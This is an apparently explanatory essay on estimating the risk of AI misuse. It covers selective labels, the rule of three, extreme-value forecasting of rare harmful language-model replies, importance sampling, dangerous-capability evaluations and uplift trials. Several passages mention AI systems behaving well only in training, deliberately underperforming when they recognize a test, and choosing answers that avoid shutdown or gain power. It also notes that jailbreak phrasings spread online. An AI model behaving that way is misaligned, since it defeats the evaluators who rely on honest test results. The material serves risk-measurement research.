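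A judge deciding bail may notice something that isn't in the file, but an automated filter deciding whether to refuse a request uses only its input. D'Amour points out that for AI systems working alone, evaluators usually know exactly what those inputs were. If the company keeps them, no unmeasured confounder can have influenced the decision. But if a filter refuses every request with a risk score above 0.8, evaluators never observe outcomes above that score, so answered and refused requests don't overlap. Valdrighi and colleagues note that two earlier remedies for selective labels in changing populations can't handle such fixed thresholds. If the model itself decides and its replies vary at random, it may refuse a borderline request once and answer it the next time. This restores some overlap near the borderline, but none for the requests it always refuses.

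Human reviewers may rely on impressions they don't record, but they often differ in how strict they are. If a company assigned suspicious accounts to reviewers at random, and one reviewer banned 5% and another 15%, the company could see from the first reviewer's cases what happened when an additional 10% of comparable accounts stayed open. It could then use contraction to compare a new banning rule with the stricter reviewer. But contraction assumes that a detained defendant can't fail to appear in court. A banned user can still open another account or switch to a competitor, so a rule that looks effective in one company's records might only move the misuse elsewhere.

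Unreviewed conversations are an easier problem, because the missing label describes something that has already happened. The equivalent problem in medicine is called verification bias. Suppose a monitoring program flags 10,000 of a million conversations and reviewers confirm misuse in 2,000 of them. Nobody has read the other 990,000, so the program could have caught nearly all of the misuse or very little of it.

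Safeguards can also hide risk by preventing the harm that would reveal it. Valdrighi and colleagues mention a high-risk prediction for a disease that leads to early treatment, which then prevents the disease. Investigations by the child-maltreatment hotline hid risk in the same way, and an AI filter can too. Imagine two services that each expect 0.1 serious incidents a year with a filter in place. The first would expect ten without its filter, which stops 99% of them. The second would still expect 0.1 without its filter, which does nothing. Each service has about a 90% chance of an incident-free year, so their records of harm would usually be identical. But removing the filters would raise the expected number of incidents to ten a year on the first service and leave it unchanged on the second.

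The requests the filter blocked can help distinguish the two services. If thousands of them asked for help attacking power stations, the filter is probably part of the reason no harm was recorded. But a blocked request shows only what someone asked for, and we would need to know Y(0) to tell whether an answer would have led to harm.

### What random review and staged release could reveal

Companies could sample unreviewed conversations without adding to the danger, since reading a conversation doesn't cause the misuse in it. In the example, suppose reviewers read a random 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find misuse in four. Each conversation they read represents 495, so the estimate is 1,980 missed cases, which would mean the program caught about half of all misuse. Because four is a small count, the true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 540 to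 5,100, and the share caught anywhere from 28% to 79%. A larger sample would narrow this range. The company could also sample suspicious conversations more heavily and adjust the weights to match. Because the company sets each conversation's chance of review, it can guarantee overlap.

This method intrudes on privacy, and the reviewer's verdict is only a proxy for actual harm. A conversation can look harmless when the user asks for just one part of a plan, and the reviewer can't see what anyone did afterward.

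A company could test a filter by answering a random share of the requests it would normally refuse, much as a lender makes trial loans to applicants it would normally reject. For mild requests, such as questions about the safe dose of a common medicine, the company might reasonably answer one in a hundred and use the rest of the conversation to judge whether refusing would have been a mistake. Doing the same with requests to make a pathogen more contagious would be indefensible, because one answer could kill people who never agreed to take part in the test. Even a long run of harmless answers would provide little evidence about the one user with the skill and intent to cause a disaster.

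Companies can avoid that experiment by testing a new filter on old requests, but they have to interpret the result carefully. Suppose that, out of a million requests, the new filter would answer 5,000 that the old one refused. If wrongly refusing and wrongly answering are equally bad, D'Amour's formula puts the bounds on the difference between the filters only one percentage point apart. That narrow range still includes uncertainty about all 5,000 requests, which is far too much if a single wrong answer could contribute to a catastrophe.

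Staged release extends limited trials to whole models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, it also launched Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios reported that it did this in collaboration with the US government. A limited release can show how often the model makes harmful mistakes, whether users get around its restrictions and how quickly defenders fix the flaws it finds. If more organizations qualified than the company could serve, it could randomly choose which received access first and compare them with those still waiting. The comparison might understate the benefit, because a fix to widely used software also protects the organizations still waiting.

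The choice of users limits what any of this can show about misuse. A company that vets its customers is like a judge who releases the safest defendants, and the good behavior of the people chosen is weak evidence of how everyone else would behave. Criminal groups had no chance of joining the vetted stage, so overlap fails for the people who matter most. Finding out what they would have done with an unprotected Mythos Preview in April would have required giving it to some of them. Limiting the trial to one country wouldn't have contained the harm, because an attacker there could break into a hospital's computers anywhere.

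## Estimating the chance of something that testing has never shown

A record without failures can still rule out high failure rates. The clinic that saw no severe reactions to a drug in 200 patients can't tell a rate of one in 10,000 from zero, but it can be sure that fewer than half of patients react severely, and nearly as sure that fewer than a tenth do. The lowest rate it can rule out with reasonable confidence is between one in 10,000 and one in ten.

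### The rule of three

Suppose each of n tests has the same chance p of failure, and no test affects another. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends using this rule when n is above 30, and addresses the advice to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications.

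The limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, for the clinic and 0.3% for 1,000 tests without a failure. Lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion tests if none fails, or about 4.7 billion if one does. For the 100 uneventful AI releases in the earlier example, the limit on the average risk per release is about 3%. That limit applies only to releases of the same kind, because the rule holds only if the tests represent the cases of interest.

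The limit is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well. It is easy to misread as an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects another misreading, that three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of failures in a future sample. If the true rate were exactly 3/n, the next n tests would produce three failures on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

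Someone who wants a probability for each possible rate, and not just a limit on the rate, has to start with a prior, a statement of what they believed before the tests. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 1,000 clean tests, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an average rate of about one in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about one in 2,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such conflicts as a reason to put real information into the prior.

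It also warns that a deliberately cautious limit can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a new drug has harmed none of 100 patients and an old one is known to harm 2%. A hospital that used the new drug's upper limit of 3% as its rate of harm would keep the old drug. Yet if all rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the new drug has an 87% chance of being safer.

### Why testing can't certify extremely reliable software

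Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is not absurd, because even at that rate, a single critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

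Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long engineers would have to test software to see a rare failure. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten.

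Littlewood and Strigini asked how much longer a program will run if it has already run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, the answer is:

Pr(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of running another ten hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. To have a 50% chance of running a billion more hours without a failure, it must first run a billion hours without one.

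A prior belief changes the formula to:

Pr(no failure in the next t hours) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

Here a and b describe the observer's starting opinion, roughly as if the observer had already seen a failures in b hours. With a = 1, the program has an even chance of lasting b + t₀ more hours. An engineer who can test for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more hours must therefore start with b = 999,000. She has to be nearly convinced before the test begins, and the test adds almost nothing.

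Evidence strong enough to justify that starting opinion is hard to find. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is far too low. Even that figure assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

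Engineers can load a bridge with twice the weight it will carry and infer that it will hold the normal weight. This kind of inference fails for software, because a small change in input can trigger a completely different result. A mathematical proof helps, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Running several independently written versions of the program helps less than one might hope, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all this evidence justifies somewhat more confidence, but far too little to claim that the chance of failure is as low as one in a billion.

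Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid the problem either. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. One program's failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% per input over a series of repairs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

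Faster computers have since made very large simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept this but say the doubt shifts to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is reliable. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

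Their original paper had suggested avoiding the problem by designing the software's surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let engineers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

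### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A company can test a language model much faster than an aircraft, but it also deploys the model on a much larger scale. After 1,000 test queries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean three million failures in a billion queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. The researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. They can estimate this by repeating the query many times. If the behavior is a specific text, they can calculate the probability directly, because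 the model assigns a probability to every word it might produce.

Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than any in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. To forecast it for a large n, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

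ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, shows that the largest values from many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume that these scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. If so, then among the highest scores:

log Pr(a query's score exceeds ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero

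Setting that probability to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one query in n exceeds, and reversing the conversion gives the elicitation probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The paper prints a minus sign before b in the first of these two lines, which seems to be a mistake.) The researchers find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

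In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a Gumbel tail every further tenfold increase cuts it by a third again. The formula therefore gives about 10⁻²·⁷ (one in 460) for the worst query in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸ (one in 60) for the worst in 100,000. A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

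Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 hazardous substances. For each substance, they gave 100,000 computer-written queries to two Claude models from 2024 and to the base versions of both. They compared the method with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

| What the researchers forecast | Average error of the Gumbel method, in powers of ten | Average error of the log-normal method, in powers of ten |
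|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance that at least one reply in the deployment shows the behavior, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been wrong by several powers of ten on average to produce an error of 1.7. The probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average error was less than two percentage points.

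The paper's introduction reports that when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That figure is for one pair of sizes, so it isn't directly comparable to the 72%, which covers the highest elicitation probability across all the sizes and models tested.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a company to release a model it should have held back. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate it.

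The third row of the table covers a danger that a search for one terrible query would miss. If each of 100,000 queries has only a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behavior, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them produces it.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model given various instructions would choose answers that increased its power or kept it from being shut down. The Gumbel forecasts were again more accurate on individual questions, with an average error of 0.05 in the highest probability compared with 0.12. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that picks such an answer on a test may not act that way during a real task.

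### Estimators that researchers can check

An earlier study, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), checked estimates of rare outputs against measured frequencies. It used three very small language models that always chose the word they rated most likely, so the only randomness was in the input, a string of words or word fragments drawn independently of one another. For each model and each of eight kinds of input, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs and recorded how often each possible next word came up. They then picked words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few to see most of those words even once.

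Two of their four methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one input in a million triggers the event. A researcher can draw inputs from a different mix in which every triggering input is 10,000 times as common, so that one in 100 triggers it. Each trigger then counts as only 1/10,000 of an event. In 10,000 runs she would see about 100 triggers, which together count as 0.01 of an event. Dividing 0.01 by the 10,000 runs gives one in a million, the true rate. In general, if p(x) is the original chance of input x and q(x) is its chance in the new mix:

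estimate = average of [p(x)/q(x) if x triggers the event, and 0 otherwise]

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without looking for a trigger. The better one splits the activity from each run into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into more than four billion hypothetical ones.

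Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and the simpler extrapolation method was barely better than always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a particular output would be practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate if we treat the outputs as random.

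In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and gave less weight to replies that the original model was less likely to produce than the unsafe one. Their results matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

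Their experiments also show that a single reply to each request reveals little about a model's safety. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B looked no safer than Llama at first, but it looked safer after more than about 1,000 replies per request.

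Comparing such methods requires a way of scoring their errors, and the choice of score can decide which method wins. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate s of a true probability r with:

loss = r/s − log(r/s) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling returns whenever it finds no trigger. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by using the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates, but a company assessing a real deployment would not have those probabilities.

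Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite:

loss = integral from r to s of (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The larger α is, the more the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates, and it penalizes them about equally when α is 1.5. Parulekar and Liu used this loss to compare the better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods with their own new method, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before, make a one-in-a-billion event. The new method did better or about equally well when both kinds of error were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's method did better because its estimates tend to be too high. A team deciding whether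 to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer Wu and Hilton's method, even though it is less accurate overall.

All these researchers could check their estimates because they were studying a computer program's behavior and could rerun the program until the event happened, which a court can't do with a defendant. They see the outcome of each run immediately, no past decision has hidden any outcomes, and a harmful reply hurts nobody if it stays in the laboratory.

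This ground truth is also limited by how many samples it is practical to run. In Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs, a word with a probability of one in a billion would turn up only about four times, so its "true" probability is a rough estimate. By the rule of three, a request that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 samples could still have a rate of up to three in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left such requests out of their comparison. Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond 1,000 times the size of their test. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but they had no deployment of that size to check it against.

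### What changes outside the laboratory

These forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could predict the difference from tests. Language models can be very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, with no attempt to make the new versions more likely to draw a harmful reply. For one request, the probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. If real users phrase things differently from the testers, a forecast that is accurate for the test wording could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

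People who want to misuse a model also adapt. Suppose a certain odd phrase defeats a model's safeguards, and a random user would type it once in ten billion queries. The forecast risk would be very low, but once someone finds the phrase and posts it online, thousands of people can copy it. The one-in-ten-billion figure was correct for random users, but it doesn't measure how long a determined attacker needs to find the phrase. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't learn from the model's replies.

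The model might also behave differently in use. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. They suggest testing on a mix of inputs broad enough to give at least a small probability to anything the model could meet in use. An estimator would then have to find bad behavior in a tiny part of that mix, which is harder than anything these studies attempted.

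Every method also needs someone to define the behavior in advance so that a program can recognize it. In most of their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues looked for one particular sentence or keyword. Angell and colleagues used another language model as the judge, but they warn that judges make mistakes and that a capable enough misaligned system could cause harm its judge doesn't notice. An attack that nobody has thought of has no keyword, and running a model a billion times won't reveal the attack's probability if no program is counting it.

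Finally, an output is only a proxy for harm. A reply with a correct fact about a dangerous substance may be useless to someone who lacks the skill or materials to act on it. The section "Dangerous-capability tests as stand-ins for harm" covers tests meant to narrow the gap between output and harm.

### The chance of an unseen kind of event

Analysts who can't define every behavior in advance might still hope to estimate the total probability of all the behaviors they haven't seen, which statisticians call the missing mass. A simple estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the share of observations that belong to a category seen exactly once. If 40 of a company's 1,000 incident reports each describe a type of incident that appears in no other report, the estimated chance that the next report describes a new type is 4%.

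The method is sound on average, because for any distribution the expected value of the estimate equals the expected missing mass in a sample one observation smaller. But an error that is small in absolute terms can be large relative to the risk. For example, if every type in the file appears at least twice, the estimate is zero. If the true missing mass is one in a million, that estimate is off by only one in a million but misses the entire risk.

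*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) examines estimates of the total probability of outcomes that have not appeared in a sample. It proves that for any estimator, there is some distribution for which the proportional error does not reliably shrink toward zero, however large the sample becomes.

The proof uses pairs of worlds that can produce the same data. Suppose two rare categories, A and B, have a combined probability of w, and all the categories rarer than them also have a combined probability of w. In the first world, A has a probability of 0.25w and B has 0.75w. In the second, these are swapped. Suppose the sample contains A and all the more common categories, but neither B nor anything rarer. The missing mass is then 0.75w + w = 1.75w in the first world and 0.25w + w = 1.25w in the second. An estimate based only on the sample must be the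 same in both worlds, although one true value is 40% higher than the other. More data would eventually distinguish these two worlds, but the same ambiguity would then arise for a rarer pair of categories.

The theorem guarantees an error of only about one part in 10,000, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the largest error they could prove. It shows that an analyst needs an assumption about the distribution to justify trusting an estimate of the missing mass, but not that every estimate is badly wrong. If rare categories are plentiful enough, as they are when probabilities follow a power law, the error in the Good–Turing estimate shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the missing mass as the data grow. If the probabilities shrink by the same fraction from each category to the next, the analyst can estimate that fraction from the common categories and use it to calculate the probabilities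 of the rest.

Mossel and Ohannessian prove a matching result for measurements on a continuous scale, where the unknown is the chance that the next value will exceed all earlier ones. The Gumbel forecasts of language-model behavior depend on an assumption of this kind, and researchers can't tell from the ten highest scores in a test whether it still holds a million queries later. They can at least run more queries and check whether the line stays straight. A company with a file of incident reports can't run that check for kinds of incident that have never occurred, and each new AI system it releases may change the distribution those reports came from.

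## Dangerous-capability tests as stand-ins for harm

Developers can count how often a model writes a dangerous reply, but the count doesn't show whether anyone could use one to do harm. To get closer to an answer, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that severe harm would require, such as planning difficult laboratory work or breaking into a protected network. A high score is still only a proxy for harm, as health spending was for patients' needs, and nobody can check it against a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

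### From test answers to harm

Suppose a company worries that its new model could help someone start an epidemic. It can ask the model exam questions about virology, or give it tools and have it complete a long task alone, as an "agent". It can also recruit volunteers, give half of them the model and compare how well the two groups perform a task. This measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the other resources they already have. After release, the company and the police can look for people who misuse the model.

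| Link in the chain | What someone can observe | Assumption needed to reach the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model's answers match the answer key | A model that answers well can also carry out a long task |
| Agent tasks | Whether the model finishes a task, usually on a computer | A person could get the same work out of the model and use it |
| Uplift trials | How much better volunteers do with the model | Attackers resemble the volunteers, and attacks resemble the tasks |
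| Real misuse | The attempts that companies or police detect | Undetected attempts are similar, and small attempts show how large ones would go |
| Catastrophic harm | Nothing so far | |

Companies can repeat the first two kinds of test for every new model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes three that OpenAI reported in November. In the first, the model estimates the chance that a biology experiment will support a hypothesis, and OpenAI checks the estimates against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the second, the model invents methods for computational biology and is graded on accuracy and novelty. OpenAI treats this as a proxy for the scientific creativity that might lead to unforeseen threats. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. The first two check the model against real data, but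 neither the model nor a user handles a real sample in any of the three.

Uplift figures depend on what researchers compare the model with. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of tasks with the tools of 2023, 30% with last year's models and 33% with a new one. The new model more than triples their success rate relative to the 2023 tools, but raises it by only a tenth relative to last year's models. Anthropic uses the tools of 2023 as its baseline, so a series of small improvements can't each pass as harmless. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the phrase doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect.

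Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio as the standard measure:

U = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it

If nobody succeeds without the AI, U is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small study, an infinite U could also be due to chance. If 2% of people could do the task unaided, a control group of 40 would have no successes about 45% of the time.

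### Thresholds

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early statement of the idea, Toby Shevlane and colleagues urged developers to test what a model could do and whether it was inclined to do harm, and to use the results in decisions about training and release. The following year, Mary Phuong and colleagues published such tests for Google's Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, hacking, and a model's ability to spread copies of itself and to reason about itself. The researchers found some early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

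Large developers have since published policies that tie release to thresholds. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, note that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon share this principle but differ substantially in how they test for a crossing. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

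Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to produce a new weapon far more damaging than COVID-19.

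When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, it struggled to reach a confident judgment about CB-1 but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. It judged that weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and judgment kept the model below CB-2. In a trial, no biology PhD graduate using the model produced a catastrophic scenario without critical flaws, although experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones.

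Anthropic used to ask whether a test could "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. Since February, its policy has put less weight on those terms and more on an overall judgment of risk. Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum score on many of the objective tests, so the company was left with performance trends, which it called highly noisy, and reports from its staff, which it called inherently subjective. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not to a capability score, and discusses this reason in its August risk report.

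The safeguards can also differ between users, as they did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version.

### When a model fails a test

If a model can't do something that an attack requires, a developer may conclude that the model doesn't enable that attack. This conclusion is sound only if the testers would have found the ability had it existed, and if the attack does require it.

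Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Let π be the chance, before testing, that the model has the ability, and s the chance that the testers find it if it's there. If they never see an ability that isn't there, then:

Pr(model has the ability | testers didn't find it) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + 1 − π]

If π is 50% and testers find a real ability 80% of the time (s = 80%), a model in which they find nothing still has a 17% chance of having the ability. If s is 99%, that chance falls to about 1%. Nobody knows s for a new model, because estimating it would require a set of models whose true abilities are already known by other means.

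Anthropic tries to raise s by testing versions without safeguards, supplying tools, rewriting prompts after failures and reporting the best score from any version. But late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, for instance by deliberately doing badly. A test covers only the model as it was that week, and outsiders may spend months building better tools around it.

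The other condition is that the ability must be necessary for the harm. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice, is a weak defense against biological misuse, because the simplest routes need only foundational laboratory skills. Many people have taken comfort from the thought that a novice with a perfect protocol would still fail without tacit knowledge, but an attacker can recruit someone who has it or choose an easier attack. A failed test would then rule out only one route to harm.

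### When a model passes

Passing tells a developer less than one might expect. Locksmiths can open most front doors, but the number of burglaries depends on who wants to break in and what stops them. For a capable model to lead to catastrophe, someone has to want the catastrophe, get useful help from the model, obtain everything else the attack needs and get past the defenses. (The section "Building a risk estimate from the steps of a scenario" covers attempts to turn capability scores into probabilities.)

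An Amazon trial shows that high ratings for a model's instructions do not guarantee that people will make better plans with them. Gupta and colleagues asked experts to rate the instructions that a pre-release model gave to people planning a fictional chemical attack. In 69% of cases, the experts rated them at least equal to an expert's own teaching. Yet by the study's standard, the resulting plans were no better than those written with an ordinary search engine. Equally good instructions may have been available elsewhere, or the participants may not have known how to use the ones they got.

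When a model fails a dangerous-capability test, developers can reduce the weaknesses of that evidence by improving elicitation and studying what attacks require. The unknowns that remain after a model passes are mostly outside the laboratory. Anthropic lists tacit knowledge, operational constraints and the difficulty of acquiring materials as factors that separate measured uplift from real risk and are still hard to quantify. As models pass more tests, developers lose the reassurance that failures gave them and have to rely on facts the tests don't measure.

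### What medicine requires of a proxy

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. Waiting for deaths in a drug trial can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure such as blood pressure.

A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still mislead. Heart attack survivors who have certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these heartbeats. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with placebos, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebos.

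In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would need to do. Let A be 1 for patients who receive the treatment and 0 for the rest, let M be the surrogate and let H be the true outcome. The treatment must affect both M and H, M must predict H, and patients with the same M must face the same risk with or without the treatment:

Pr(H = 1 | M, A = 1) = Pr(H = 1 | M, A = 0)

The surrogate must account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. In an invented example, one group of 1,000 people takes no drug, a second group of 1,000 takes one blood-pressure drug, and a third group of 1,000 takes another. Each drug controls blood pressure in 700 of the 1,000 people who take it.

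| | Strokes among people with controlled pressure | Strokes among people with high pressure | Total strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 4 of 200 (2%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 84 |
| Drug that works only by lowering pressure | 14 of 700 (2%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 44 |
| Drug that also damages arteries | 56 of 700 (8%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 86 |

A researcher who measured only blood pressure would rate the drugs as equally good. To find the difference, she needs stroke data on treated and untreated people, and on people with controlled and uncontrolled blood pressure. Even then, a surrogate that works for one type of drug may fail for another. Researchers therefore like to compare many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

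For AI, the treatment is access to a model, the surrogate might be success at a laboratory task, and the outcome is a catastrophe. Prentice's equation would require that someone who can do the task is equally dangerous whether she learned it from a model or from years of training. That could easily be false, because the model might also help her avoid detection, or might refuse to help with the next step. And since no catastrophe has happened with or without access to a model, every rate in the table would be zero. The equation would then hold for any surrogate, even one unrelated to the outcome, and the other conditions, that the treatment affects the outcome and that the surrogate predicts it, couldn't be tested.

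Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Researchers could describe tasks along several dimensions, measure how similar they are, and show that performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks. They suggest extending the findings to a dangerous task only if the proxy explains at least a quarter of the variation in performance on the other safe tasks. That would weed out bad proxies, but going from safe tasks to a dangerous one would still be an extrapolation of the kind King and Zeng warned about.

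Earlier links in the chain are easier to validate. An uplift trial measures what people manage to do with and without a model, so it can show whether benchmark scores (results on a standard set of questions or tasks) predict those outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using trial results to fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that not every model would need its own trial. So far, very few trials are available for fitting the formula.

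### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that stand in for steps in producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

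Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about as compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters as with the models more than doubling it.

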